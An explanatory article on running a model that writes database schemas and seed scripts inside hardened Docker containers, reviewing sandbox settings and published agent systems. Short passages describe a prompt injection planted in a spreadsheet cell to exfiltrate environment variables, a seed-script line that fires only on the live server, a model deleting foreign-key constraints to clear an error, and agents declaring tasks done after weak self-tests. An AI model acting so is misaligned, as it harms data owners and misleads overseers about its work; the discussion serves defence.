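# Running a Language Model in a Sandboxed Container to Generate Database Schemas and Seed Scripts

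## What the model produces and where it runs

A language model can design a database and write the program that fills it with starting data. The model usually needs to test its code before delivering it, and code that nobody has read can do damage when it runs. Some developers therefore confine the work to a container, an isolated environment on a computer, and pass only the finished files to the machine that will use them. The practice combines two older ones, generating database code with language models and isolating untrusted programs. It seems to have no founding paper or standard name. Companies that make software for AI agents document most of its parts, generally for ordinary programming work.

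The model's output leaves the container as text and remains text until a machine outside runs it. The container no longer isolates it at that point, so the kind of text the model writes matters a good deal.

### Schemas, seed scripts and migrations

A relational database stores data in tables, with a row for each item and a column for each fact about it. The schema defines the tables' columns, the type of value each column may hold, and the constraints, which are rules the database enforces on every row. Developers usually write the schema in SQL, the common language of relational databases.

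A language model can draft a schema from a single sample record. In an example from *An advanced AI driven database system* (2025), the record was a dated purchase of headphones for 149.99. The model returned an SQL statement that creates a `purchases` table with four columns: a whole-number `id` as the primary key (the column that identifies each row), text for the product, a decimal with two places for the price, and a date. One record cannot show that ids never repeat or that prices never need a third decimal place. The model supplied both from convention, as a human designer would, and convention is sometimes wrong. The example does not cover where the statement would run.

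A seed script is a program or a list of SQL statements that fills a new database with starting data. Supabase's *Seeding your database*, a guide from a database hosting company, describes seeding as usually a way to add sample or default records for testing and development. A migration is a script that changes an existing database from one schema to another. Ruby on Rails' *Active Record Migrations*, the manual of a popular web framework, describes each migration as a new version of the database. The schema starts empty, and each migration adds or removes tables, columns or indexes. Rails keeps the steps in migration files and updates a separate schema file to match the result.

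Seed scripts and migrations are code that a machine runs with whatever permissions it has at the time. A Rails migration that removes a column also deletes the column's data. Supabase advises developers to put only insertions in a seed file, but its tools accept any SQL statement there, including one that deletes a table. These files are often written in general-purpose programming languages instead of SQL. Rails migrations are Ruby classes, and the Supabase guide includes a seed script in TypeScript. Scripts in these languages can also do things unrelated to filling tables, such as opening files and making network connections.

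A schema file is a milder case of the same thing. The database executes it statement by statement, even though people read it as a description, and the name `schema.sql` doesn't prevent a line in it from doing something other than defining the schema.

### A clinic database

Take a small clinic that wants a database with three tables, for doctors, patients and appointments, and some invented data to test it with: 8 doctors, 200 patients and 1,000 appointments. The model delivers two files. The first, `schema.sql`, might read in part:

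```sql
CREATE TABLE doctors (
  id         INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  full_name  TEXT NOT NULL,
  specialty  TEXT NOT NULL
);

-- patients: id, full_name, born_on

CREATE TABLE appointments (
  id          INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  doctor_id   INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES doctors(id),
  patient_id  INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES patients(id),
  starts_at   TIMESTAMP NOT NULL
);
```

The two lines with `REFERENCES` are foreign keys. They make the database refuse an appointment whose doctor or patient does not exist, so the order of work matters: doctors and patients first, appointments last. The second file, `seed.py`, is a program in Python:

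```python
import os, random
from datetime import datetime, timedelta
import psycopg                      # library for talking to PostgreSQL

random.seed(7)
with psycopg.connect(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"]) as db:
    for n in range(1, 9):
        db.execute("INSERT INTO doctors VALUES (%s, %s, %s)",
                   (n, f"Doctor {n}", "general practice"))
    # ... 200 patients in the same way ...
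    for n in range(1, 1001):
        start = datetime(2027, 1, 4, 9) + timedelta(days=n // 8, hours=n % 8)
        db.execute("INSERT INTO appointments VALUES (%s, %s, %s, %s)",
                   (n, random.randint(1, 8), random.randint(1, 200), start))
```

`seed.py` reads the address of the database it fills, and normally the password too, from `DATABASE_URL`, an environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts). Depending on that value, the script either fills an empty test database or writes a thousand invented appointments into the clinic's real one. The script needs the `os` module to read the variable, and that module would also let it read every other environment variable and delete files. None of this is suspicious, since many seed scripts written by people look the same.

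The call `random.seed(7)` uses "seed" in a different sense, as the starting number for a random generator, so that every run produces the same appointments. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) also uses the word this way. In its system, a language model reads a set of business questions and works out the entities and relationships that a database would need to answer them. Designs that are invalid or yield poor data go back to the model with specific feedback. Once a design passes, a seeded generator makes the rows without the model. The same stored design and seed give the same rows again, but a fresh run of the whole pipeline may give a different schema. The clinic's model writes the generator as well as the design. A host that used the paper's method instead would probably have much less unfamiliar code to run, because the model would supply only a design and the generator would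 stay the same from one job to the next.

### From the request to the database

Docker, which makes the best-known container software, describes a container in *What is a container?* as an ordinary process with its own set of files, its own view of the system's processes and network, and optional limits on memory and processor use. A container normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) write in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* that the package from which a container starts should include only the application's own programs and libraries, with the kernel providing the rest. A virtual machine has its own kernel and isolates more strongly. "Sandbox" is a broader term for any enforced boundary around a running program.

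The host is the machine or service, outside the container, that receives the model's files. It may be a developer's laptop that also runs the container, or a server belonging to a company that rents containers from somebody else.

For the clinic, the work goes in this order:

1. A user describes the database. The host starts a fresh container and copies in what the job needs, say a written brief and a spreadsheet with a few sample patients.
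2. The model drafts the two files and tests them in the container. The program that makes this possible is the agent loop: it sends text to the model, carries out the actions that the model requests, and returns the results, error messages included.
3. The export step copies `schema.sql` and `seed.py` out of the container to the host.
4. Consumers on the host use the files. A consumer is any program, model or person outside the container that reads or runs an exported file: the database server that executes `schema.sql`, the Python interpreter that runs `seed.py`, a colleague who reviews both.

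The closest documented system is probably OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents*, although it migrates programs from one OpenAI programming interface to another and involves no database. For each of two small services, the host creates a new sandbox, by default a Docker container, and copies in the service's code and a written brief. The agent has up to 30 model turns to run the existing tests, edit the code, check that it compiles, and rerun the tests. The host then receives a report and a patch (a file that lists the changes), writes a log, and deletes the sandbox. OpenAI recommends that developers return the patch for review instead of applying it automatically. The clinic's system produces two new files instead of a patch, and its developers may be more tempted to skip the review because running a seed script is the quickest way to find out whether it works.

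What a generated script can read, change or contact depends on where it runs. In the container, `seed.py` can access the sample spreadsheet and a test database. On a host where `DATABASE_URL` points to the clinic's live system, the same script can access real medical records. Deleting the container after the export removes whatever the model left inside it, but not the exported copies.

The model can cause harm by mistake. For example, it might add a line that empties all three tables before filling them, so that the script can run twice without errors. That is sensible on a test database but would delete real data on the live one. An attacker can also cause harm through prompt injection, in which text that the model reads steers it away from its user's instructions. A cell in the sample spreadsheet might contain an instruction to add a line to `seed.py` that sends all environment variables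 to an outside address. If the model complies, the line may fail harmlessly in a container without network access and then work on the host. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* advises designing agent systems on the assumption that such attempts will come.

### Three meanings of "the model runs in a container"

People use this phrase for three different set-ups, and the container holds different things in each.

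In the most literal one, the model's weights run there. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so the entire computation happens inside. *Building Models of Neurological Language* (2025) describes Docker set-ups of this sort, which package model weights with fixed versions of Python and the system libraries. Their purpose is consistency between one machine and the next; protection from the model's output does not come into it. A container like this can work with no connection to a model provider, at the price of the hardware that a model needs. (The same project also has scripts that send questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, for comparison.)

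More commonly, the agent loop runs in the container and calls a model on a provider's servers. The container then needs a network route to the provider and usually an API key, the secret string that identifies the customer. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes the key as the main security risk, since generated code running in the same container might steal it. Chase, who writes for the agent-software company LangChain, also gives two reasons for accepting that risk: the set-up closely resembles working on one's own machine, and the agent has direct access to its files.

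The remaining option is to run only the generated code in the container. The agent loop stays outside and calls the container whenever it needs to run a command or edit a file. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends this split, with the loop, the approvals and the logs on trusted machines. The loop doesn't have to run on the user's machine. In OpenAI's *Architecture*, OpenAI hosts the loop, and the commands can run in a remote sandbox, in a Docker container or on the user's laptop, which may provide no isolation.

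Anthropic has tried running the loop both inside and outside the container. According to its *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers first put the loop, the session log and the generated code in one container. When a container failed, the session was lost. Credentials sat alongside untrusted code, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose them. The engineers then moved the loop out and made the credentials unreachable from the sandbox. Sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use, so the median time to the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%. Chase notes that running the loop outside causes a network delay on every call to the sandbox, which adds up in jobs with many small steps. The delay would hardly matter for a schema that takes a few dozen test runs.

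Running the agent loop inside or outside the container does not keep the input private if the model is remote. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for users of its programming agent Claude Code, warns that prompts and the files the agent reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox. If the clinic's sample spreadsheet contains real patients, their details go to the provider when the agent reads it. The guide also describes a lighter option that restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools work directly on the host. An agent in that mode could write `seed.py` directly into the project folder, with no export step at which to stop it.

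Where the weights and the loop run determines whether a provider's key, the session log, or neither is at risk while the model works. The placement makes little difference afterwards, because the host ends up with the same two files in every case.

### OpenAI's sandbox of 2021

Researchers have confined model-written programs almost since models began writing useful ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code, and measured it by running the programs it wrote. The evaluation used 164 programming problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and drew 200 attempts per problem. This produced 32,800 programs, too many for people to read before running them. The best-known version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt at each, so most of the programs were presumably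 wrong in some way. The public code from which the model had learned was also known to include malicious software.

Chen and colleagues built a sandbox to prevent the programs from modifying the host or network, keeping a foothold there after the test, accessing sensitive resources, or stealing data. They considered ordinary containers too weak for this, because software like Docker can share the host's resources with a container, and a malicious program might use them to compromise the host. They chose gVisor, which emulates those resources and so adds another boundary between the container and the host. Firewall rules blocked all incoming and outgoing network connections except those the experiment needed.

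All four prohibitions suit the stage at which the clinic's model is testing its drafts. The Codex researchers needed only a score for each program, so no program had to run anywhere else after its tests. The clinic, however, needs to run `seed.py` on the host, where the script must modify a database and hold the password to it, so at least two of the four prohibitions have to be relaxed there. This raises the question of which limits on the two files come from the container and which the host has to supply.

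## How the model writes and tests a schema inside the container

The model usually runs `schema.sql` and `seed.py` several times before the host receives them. The container makes these runs low-risk because a failed attempt can damage only a disposable test database. The quality of the files depends largely on which faults the runs can detect.

### A failed run in the clinic database

The agent loop first gives the model the clinic's brief and the sample spreadsheet. The model settles on three tables, writes the two files, and asks the loop to run them against an empty PostgreSQL database in the container. Suppose the first draft of `seed.py` has the right code in the wrong order, with the appointments at the top. `schema.sql` runs without trouble, and then `seed.py` stops at its first insertion:

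```text
psycopg.errors.ForeignKeyViolation: insert or update on table "appointments"
violates foreign key constraint "appointments_doctor_id_fkey"
DETAIL:  Key (doctor_id)=(6) is not present in table "doctors".
```

The loop passes this text back to the model. It includes the table's name, the broken rule and the missing value, which is about all a model needs to work out that the doctors must be inserted first. The script inserts all its rows in one transaction, which the database either keeps in full or discards, so the failed attempt leaves no rows behind. The model moves the appointments to the end and requests another run. This time the script finishes, and the model stops after a query counts 8 doctors, 200 patients and 1,000 appointments.

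Running code helps improve it mainly because the run produces messages like this one. The model drafted the code from general knowledge of databases, and the message added information about this particular draft.

The model could instead remove the error by deleting the two `REFERENCES` clauses from the schema and leaving the script in its original order. The appointments would load before the doctors and patients, the row counts would be the same, and every appointment would still have a real doctor and a real patient. But the database would now accept an appointment with a doctor who doesn't exist. To catch this, somebody has to think to write a test that inserts such an appointment and checks that the database rejects it.

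Some faults cause no error. The finished `seed.py` spreads its appointments over 126 consecutive days from Monday 4 January 2027, which puts 281 of them on Saturdays and Sundays. PostgreSQL accepts them all, but if the clinic closes at weekends, more than a quarter of the appointments are wrong. The model will detect this only if the brief mentions opening hours and a test checks them.

### Agent World Model

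One of the most detailed published accounts of the loop comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a large number of small applications in which to train AI agents by trial and error. Their system, Agent World Model, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write 1,000 of them, each with its own database. From 100 names of popular websites, the model first invented or described 1,000 services such as shops, booking systems and project trackers. It then built each one in a fixed order:

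1. The model writes ten tasks that a user of the service might want done. These serve as the requirements for everything after them.
2. It designs a schema for SQLite, a database system that keeps a whole database in one file. The prompt asks for only the tables and columns that the tasks need. A task about cancelling an order, for instance, implies an orders table with a status column.
3. It writes sample data as SQL insertions, after working out what must already exist for each task to be possible. A task that updates a product's stock needs a product with some stock.
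4. It specifies an interface, the list of operations ("tools") that an agent may perform on the data.
5. It writes a server in Python that carries out those operations on the database.
6. It writes code that compares the database before and after an agent's attempt at a task, to help judge whether the agent succeeded.

Starting from tasks makes gaps in a schema easier to notice. The clinic's `appointments` table has no status column, so the only way to cancel an appointment is to delete it, along with any record that the patient booked. A designer who had first written down "cancel Thursday's appointment and keep it in the history" would probably have noticed the problem.

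The applications are fairly large, averaging 18.5 tables, 129 rows of sample data, 35.1 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of server code. Wang and colleagues separated the interface from the server code because pilot runs that went straight to code often produced inconsistent interfaces. The model writes every sample row itself, which is practical for 129 rows but would be wasteful for the clinic's 1,208. Even at 129 rows each, the sample data cost $13.75 per hundred applications, compared with $3.59 for the schemas and about $57 for the whole process.

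The system runs each component as soon as the model writes it. If a run fails, the system captures the full error trace, and a separate model call condenses it into a few hundred words at most, with the likely cause and a suggested fix. The system adds this summary to the original prompt and has the model write a new version, up to five times. More than 85% of components worked at the first attempt, and the rest needed just over one correction on average. To help prevent the clinic's mistake, the prompt for sample data also includes an instruction to insert rows in an order that respects foreign keys.

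The system accepts a schema if fewer than 10% of its tables fail, so a schema with 18 or 19 tables can lose one and still pass. It allows a similar share of failed insertions. For the clinic's data, the same rule would allow the loss of up to 120 rows, which might be harmless in test data but would be unacceptable in a list of real patients. The server, however, must start without any error. If a component still exceeds its limit after the last retry, the system keeps the attempt with the fewest errors and continues.

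Many of the finished applications have bugs. Wang and colleagues had two other models examine a sample of 100, and GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. People who inspected the bugs traced 44% to unusual inputs that the code did not handle and 14% to operations that conflict with database constraints, such as foreign keys. Most of these applications had presumably started correctly and answered the system's test calls. The models estimated that the bugs blocked only 11 to 14% of tasks, and agents trained in the applications improved on outside benchmarks. The applications were therefore good enough for training agents, but a clinic that wants to keep its records for years needs higher quality.

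*Agent World Model*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, describes running the generated components in "an isolated environment" but does not specify a container, network rules or the code's permissions, either in its account of the method or in its appendix on implementation. In the guide to the released software, the user stores an API key in an environment variable and types the generation commands into an ordinary shell, and no step starts a container. Unless the software isolates the generated code internally, that code runs with the user's own permissions and can read the key.

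During training, Agent World Model runs up to 1,024 copies of the applications at once, each with its own database file, so that one agent's changes don't affect another's. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, similarly documents a server that gives each session an isolated subprocess. This separation protects the sessions from one another but does little to protect the host, because an ordinary subprocess can open the same files and make the same network connections as the program that started it. Agent World Model is good evidence that the loop can produce working databases in bulk, but it provides almost no evidence about how to confine the code.

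### Testing in one container for use in another

*Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to write practical exercises for training other agents. The exercises cover 39 subjects, including databases, for which the suggested topics include schema design and migrations. The agent works inside a Docker container that holds a worked example and a skeleton of the exercise, which is a folder with a placeholder for every required file. It fills in the instructions, a reference solution, tests, and a Dockerfile, the recipe Docker uses to build a container. Then it runs the solution and the tests and checks that all the parts agree. If anything fails, it fixes the problem and repeats all the checks.

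The agent has no permission to use Docker, so it cannot build the container that its own Dockerfile describes, and whoever attempts the exercise will work in that container. If the agent installs a library by hand while working, its tests can use the library, but the finished exercise will not include it. The agent's instructions include a warning about this and require the package to contain or install everything it needs. The clinic has the same problem on a small scale because `seed.py` imports `psycopg`, which is installed in the container but may be missing from the host.

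Pan and colleagues produced about 15,000 exercises this way, with more than 85% of attempts succeeding. When they had a model attempt the exercises, it passed the tests in 5,004 of 14,040 tries. They interpret the low pass rate as a sign that the exercises are difficult, but it could also be low because some exercises are defective.

An agent's tests of its own work can pass even when the work is wrong. Pan and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters and studied 146 of its failures on a separate benchmark. In about a third of them, the model's own checks had passed before the benchmark's tests failed. In one case, the model wrote a filter to remove malicious code from web pages and tested it on five attacks of its own choosing, while the benchmark used more than 400. In 80% of the failures, the model had declared the task finished. Another run got stuck in a program that displays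 long text and sent it the same keystrokes for 699 consecutive steps, which is a good reason to set a fixed limit on the number of steps in the loop.

This was a small model, and the strongest current ones surely make such mistakes less often. But a model of any size that misreads the clinic's brief is likely to repeat the error in the schema, the seed script and the tests, so all three will be consistent with each other.

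### Resets and restarts

Running the seeding code a second time can expose faults that the first run does not. In *WebHarbor*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build offline copies of 153 real websites, each in a container with a SQLite database of catalogue entries and invented customers. Agents that train on these sites have to start from the same data every time, so the coding agents' instructions include unusually strict seeding tests. A coding agent starts the site from its seed database, runs all the seeding functions again, resets the site and restarts it. After each operation, it compares the running database with the seed file byte by byte. In a separate test, it makes a change through the website, restarts the site without resetting it, and checks that the change is still there.

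To pass, a seeding function must stop before writing anything if its data already exists. The instructions rule out checking row by row, because even a transaction that adds no rows can alter SQLite's internal records and so change the file.

The clinic's `seed.py` would fail such a test. On its second run it tries to insert doctor 1 again, and PostgreSQL rejects the duplicate key. A model that gets this error may well add the line that empties the tables first, which is safe only on a test database. Under the rule in *WebHarbor*, the script would delete nothing and would simply stop if the `doctors` table already had rows. The clinic could not use the byte comparison, because PostgreSQL stores a database in many files that change in ordinary use, but it could export the rows after each run and compare those.

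Identical bytes show that the data is repeatable, but the database can still be wrong. In a pilot study of 26 *WebHarbor* sites, 13 had visual faults or unsuitable images and 14 had broken or shallow functions. Coding agents often overlook such defects, while human reviewers notice them quickly. Humans reviewed each site two or three times, taking one to two hours each time.

*WebHarbor*'s coding agents also build the containers and start test copies themselves, which the agent in *Meta-Task* cannot do. They can therefore test a site in the form others will use. To do this, they need some control over Docker, which is a considerable permission to give a program whose mistakes the container is supposed to confine.

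### What validation adds

Kniazev, Kravchenko and colleagues (2026), in *app.build*, tried to measure the effect of checks like these. Their system builds a web application from a written request in three stages: the schema, then the API (the functions through which other programs read and change the data), then the user interface. At each stage it runs the model's code in a sandbox, applies automatic checks, and either accepts the result or sends the errors back to the model to fix.

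The order allows later stages to test earlier ones. In one job, a plant care tracking application, the schema passed its own checks immediately, but the API functions then failed their tests because foreign key constraints were missing, and those failures led to a repair. The clinic's model would create the same gap if it deleted its `REFERENCES` clauses, so a system that builds and tests something on top of the schema has a fair chance of finding it. But because the order is fixed, the model also produced a database and a full API when somebody asked for a birthday greeting page, and the result failed the check against the request.

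For the measurement, the system built applications from 30 requests with all checks on, and again with one type of check removed at a time. People judged the results. An application counted as viable if it started and broadly matched the request.

| Checks in use | Viable applications | Mean quality (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.3% | 8.06 |
| No tests of the API functions | 80.0% | 7.78 |
| No linting (automatic checks of code style and structure) | 80.0% | 8.25 |
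| No browser tests | 90.0% | 8.62 |

Removing any of the validation checks raised the share of viable applications, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that validation makes the output reliable. The browser tests did the most harm. They often rejected working applications, for instance because a button had an unexpected internal name or the test looked for data before the page had loaded it.

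The API function tests look more valuable than the table suggests. Without them, the share of applications that passed a human check on viewing and editing records fell from 90% to 60%. The ones that failed started and looked right but mishandled their data. The sample is small, since only 19 of the 30 applications in the full set-up had records to view or edit, and the drop is roughly six applications, but the result fits the clinic's case. Tests that insert, change and delete rows are probably the ones worth having for a schema, and they are also the ones that need a running database.

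Kniazev and colleagues never ran the system with every check turned off, so their results don't show how much the whole cycle of running and repairing contributes. *Agent World Model* gives a rough idea of the minimum contribution. Up to 15% of its components failed when first run, and nobody would have known which ones without running them.

### What a successful run leaves open

Starting without an error is a weak test, because an application can start and still not do what was requested. When Kniazev and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, 43% of its applications started but only 30% also matched the request. Many of the others that started were just "under construction" placeholder pages.

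Even a thorough test applies only to the database and software in the container. Suppose the container had no PostgreSQL server and the model tested a version of its script on SQLite instead. SQLite enforces foreign keys only if the connection turns enforcement on. The draft with the appointments at the top would have run successfully, and the error would have first appeared on the clinic's host.

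The contents of the database matter just as much. The test database is empty when `seed.py` starts, but a live one already has a doctor with the number 1, so the script would stop when it tried to add another. Permissions also differ, so a script with full rights over its test database may be unable to create a table on the host, or may be able to reach several other databases on the same server.

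Deliberate sabotage is even harder to find by testing. After a successful prompt injection, `seed.py` might contain a line that acts only when `DATABASE_URL` includes the name of the clinic's live server. That name never appears in the container, so the line would do nothing there, no matter how many times the model ran the script.

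## How the container limits files, processes and resources

A hidden line in `seed.py` can do only what the Linux kernel allows the script's process to do. Docker restricts that process using several kernel features. Some apply to every container, and others apply only if the person who starts the container enables them.

### The Linux mechanisms

Namespaces control what a process can see, giving a container its own view of files, processes and the network. `seed.py` cannot open the clinic's accounts folder on the host because no path inside the container leads there, and it cannot stop the host's web server because the container's process list does not include it. Namespaces do not limit how much a process uses, so they alone would not stop a program in the container from taking all of the machine's memory.

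Control groups, or cgroups, limit the total memory, processor time and number of processes a container can use. The kernel kills a program when the container runs out of memory, makes programs wait when they have used up their share of processor time, and refuses to start new processes once the container reaches its process limit. If a bug makes `seed.py` build a list of ten billion appointments, a memory limit lets the kernel kill the script before it takes the memory that other programs on the host need. Docker sets no memory or processor limit by default.

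Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to do things such as open a file or start a process. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of them, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, and a custom filter can block more. A filter can block a script from opening files, but it can't distinguish one file from another. If a script needs to open even one file, the filter has to let it open every file that its namespace and the file permissions allow.

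The root user on Linux can traditionally do anything, and the kernel divides that power into about 40 capabilities, such as the right to change network settings. Docker gives a container's root user only some of these capabilities, and an option removes the rest. Running the container as an ordinary user is safer still. Unless the Docker service is configured otherwise, root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host, so a root process that escapes the container may have root access to the host's files.

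A container can normally change its own copy of the files it started with. These changes take up space on the host's disk and last until somebody deletes the container. A read-only file system prevents this. Programs that need to write something then use a scratch directory that exists only in memory and disappears when the container stops.

### A hardened command for the clinic

Anthropic publishes a hardened Docker command for running an agent in a container. The version below adapts it to the clinic. It is meant for a setup where the agent loop runs outside the container and sends commands into it. The host must already have built an image (the package a container starts from) with Python, `psycopg`, PostgreSQL and an ordinary user with ID 1000.

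```bash
docker run --rm --detach \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=100m \
  --tmpfs /work:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=500m,uid=1000 \
  --memory 2g \
  --cpus 2 \
  --pids-limit 100 \
  --log-opt max-size=10m \
  --network none \
  --volume /srv/clinic/input:/input:ro \
  clinic-image
```

`--detach` runs the container in the background, and `--rm` deletes it once it stops. `--user` starts everything as the ordinary user, which PostgreSQL requires anyway, since it will not run as root. `--cap-drop ALL` removes every capability. Some programs carry a "setuid" mark that makes them run with their owner's rights, whoever starts them, and `no-new-privileges` cancels this effect. The command sets no seccomp profile, so Docker's default filter applies. A stricter one would require finding out which system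 calls PostgreSQL and Python need.

`--read-only` makes the container's files read-only, and the two `--tmpfs` lines add 100 MB of writable scratch space in `/tmp` and 500 MB in `/work`, where the model keeps its drafts and the test database. That is ample for a new PostgreSQL installation and 1,208 small rows. In both directories, `nosuid` makes Linux ignore setuid bits, and `noexec` prevents programs from being executed directly. Scripts can still run through an interpreter. For example, `python /work/seed.py` works because Linux executes Python, which is stored elsewhere, and Python only reads the script.

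`/work` is scratch space, so stopping the container erases everything in it, including finished files. Docker's copy command cannot read scratch directories like this one, so the loop has to read out `schema.sql` and `seed.py` by running a command inside the container before the container stops.

`--memory`, `--cpus` and `--pids-limit` set cgroup limits of 2 GB of memory, two processors' worth of time and 100 processes. Scratch files count towards the 2 GB. `--log-opt` limits the size of the log on the host where Docker saves whatever the container's main process prints. Without this limit, even a read-only container could fill the host's disk. `--network none` removes all outside connections but leaves the internal one that `seed.py` can use to reach the test database. `--volume` mounts the folder with the brief and the sample spreadsheet at `/input`, and `ro` makes it read-only.

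| Resource | With a plain `docker run` | With the clinic's command |
|---|---|---|
| Host files | None, unless somebody mounts a folder | The input folder, for reading |
| Other processes on the host | Hidden | Hidden |
| The host's Docker service | Out of reach, unless somebody mounts its socket | The same |
| Memory | As much as the host has | 2 GB, including scratch files |
| Processor time | As much as the host has | Two processors' worth |
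| Disk | All free space where Docker keeps its data | About 10 MB of logs |

Hardening makes the most difference to memory, processor time and disk, where a plain container has practically no limits. It makes little difference to host files and the Docker service, which a plain container cannot reach unless somebody deliberately gives it access. An agent that builds containers, like the coding agents in *WebHarbor*, needs a Docker service, and the easy way to provide one is to mount the host's own socket (the file through which programs give Docker instructions). Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that this gives the agent full access to the user's environment. The agent could then start another container with any settings, so the other restrictions in the clinic's command would offer little protection.

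### Settings in published systems

*AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but shorter list of limits. Its system uses a team of language-model agents to fix bugs, and every code change must run in a new Docker container with 512 MB of memory, half a processor, at most 64 processes and no network. Each run can last up to 30 seconds, and the system then deletes the container whatever the outcome. The time limit is a useful addition because Docker's `run` command has no such option, so the host must enforce it.

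The clinic's job would fit within these limits, since PostgreSQL needs fewer than ten processes of its own plus one for each connection. But the image contains little besides Python, and the model could not install a database server without a network. Kumar and colleagues do not mention dropping capabilities, using a read-only file system or running code as an ordinary user. The standard Python image runs programs as root, so the generated code probably has the reduced powers that root has inside a container. Strict limits can also make tasks fail. In a sample of 30 failed tasks, four failed because of the environment or tools, with causes that included mismatched library versions and test suites that needed more than 30 seconds.

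*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) restricts files more tightly. It describes a research assistant that a laboratory runs on its own machines and that sometimes writes Python to analyse data or draw figures. That code runs in a fixed image with a read-only file system and one scratch directory. It cannot install packages, and its memory, processes and running time are limited, though the description of the sandbox does not give the sizes of those limits. The sandbox also has "no network namespace", which must mean no network access, because a process without its own network namespace would share the host's connections.

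Two of Fischer and colleagues' design decisions would suit the clinic. First, the sandbox is active from the first `import` line, because importing a Python module executes code in it. Loading `seed.py` on the host just to check that it was well formed would already run part of it. Second, the surrounding program, not the model, controls what goes into the sandbox. They expect a model with that choice to favour whatever takes the least work. Python always runs in the sandbox, while C++ is only compiled and R is only checked for syntax errors, and each result is labelled to show the user which of these happened.

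NVIDIA's *sandbox hardening* lists another set of restrictions: all capabilities dropped except the one for using low-numbered network ports, up to 512 processes, a read-only file system and 64 MB of scratch space. It also notes that an image cannot enforce the dropping of capabilities, so this must be done when the container is started. The memory limit and most of the other settings in the clinic's command must also be set then. They apply only to the container started with that command, and no longer restrict `seed.py` once it is moved out.

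Many agents run with less isolation than a container provides. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source programming agents and finds that five run commands in Docker containers. Three, including Google's Gemini CLI, run them directly in the user's shell with no isolation. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the operating system's sandboxing. The remaining four have other arrangements, such as keeping a hidden copy of the project's history, which lets the user undo changes but does not restrict what the agent can do.

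### A shared kernel, gVisor or a microVM

All the settings in the clinic's command depend on the kernel to enforce them correctly, so a serious flaw in that shared kernel could let a process bypass the namespaces, the limits and the filter together. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) describes this in terms of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that have to work correctly for the isolation to hold. For an ordinary container, that includes the whole Linux kernel. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which has a competing product, but this part of their argument is widely accepted, and the Codex researchers chose gVisor in 2021 for much the same reason.

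gVisor is a program that acts as a kernel for the container. It intercepts the script's system calls and handles most of them itself, with only limited use of the real kernel. An attacker would have to defeat gVisor first and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses.

A microVM goes further and gives each container or agent its own complete Linux kernel, running on virtual hardware. A flaw in that kernel does not directly endanger the host. The host's security now depends on the hypervisor, which creates the virtual machine, and the code that emulates devices such as disks. Firecracker, a common choice for agent sandboxes, emulates only a few devices to keep that code small.

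Moore and Zenla rank gVisor below microVMs because it still shares a kernel and file system with the host. They also criticise Firecracker because it relies on KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, which keeps the host's kernel in the trusted computing base. Edera instead uses Xen, a separate hypervisor. Anthropic, by contrast, rates both gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent" if correctly set up, and adds that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor and device code. The objection to Firecracker is correct but perhaps overstated, since code in a microVM can use far less of the host's kernel than code in an ordinary container.

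Start-up times are less informative than they look:

| System | Start-up time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (restricted process, no container) | About 6 ms | Measured by Wang and Zheng |
| Docker | About 260 ms | Measured by Wang and Zheng |
| Docker | 381 ms | Measured by Moore and Zenla |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | Listed by Wang and Zheng, not measured |
| Firecracker | About 100 ms | Listed by Wang and Zheng, not measured |
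| Firecracker | Under 125 ms | Stated by Anthropic |
| Edera | About 1,120 ms | Measured by Moore and Zenla |

Several of these figures come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a sandbox that restricts an ordinary process through the kernel's own access rules, without an image or root privileges. The figures show a shorter start time for Firecracker than for Docker, but they come from different machines, and the Firecracker figure probably measures booting a minimal virtual machine, while the Docker figure measures preparing an image and running a command. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which runs every agent job in its own Firecracker machine, reports a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Fetching packages and images can take much longer than setting up the isolation, and *Readie* (2026) identifies this as the cause of long start-up times in existing agent sandboxes.

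Start-up time matters little for the clinic, because the host starts one container for the whole job and the model then works for minutes. Fast starts are more useful to agents that open a new sandbox for every command, dozens of times a minute, which is the use Wang and Zheng had in mind. They still recommend a microVM where hostile customers share a machine.

Running speed could matter more. Pure calculation is about as fast under gVisor as without it, but Anthropic gives a slowdown of about 2 times for simple system calls and between 10 and 200 times for programs that constantly open and close files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents under gVisor, reports much milder effects, with 2 to 5 milliseconds added to each new network connection and sequential file reads slowed by 20 to 40%. The two accounts describe different workloads, so they don't conflict. A PostgreSQL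 server keeps its files open, so its slowdown would probably be closer to the milder figures, except when it creates a new installation, which involves many hundreds of small files.

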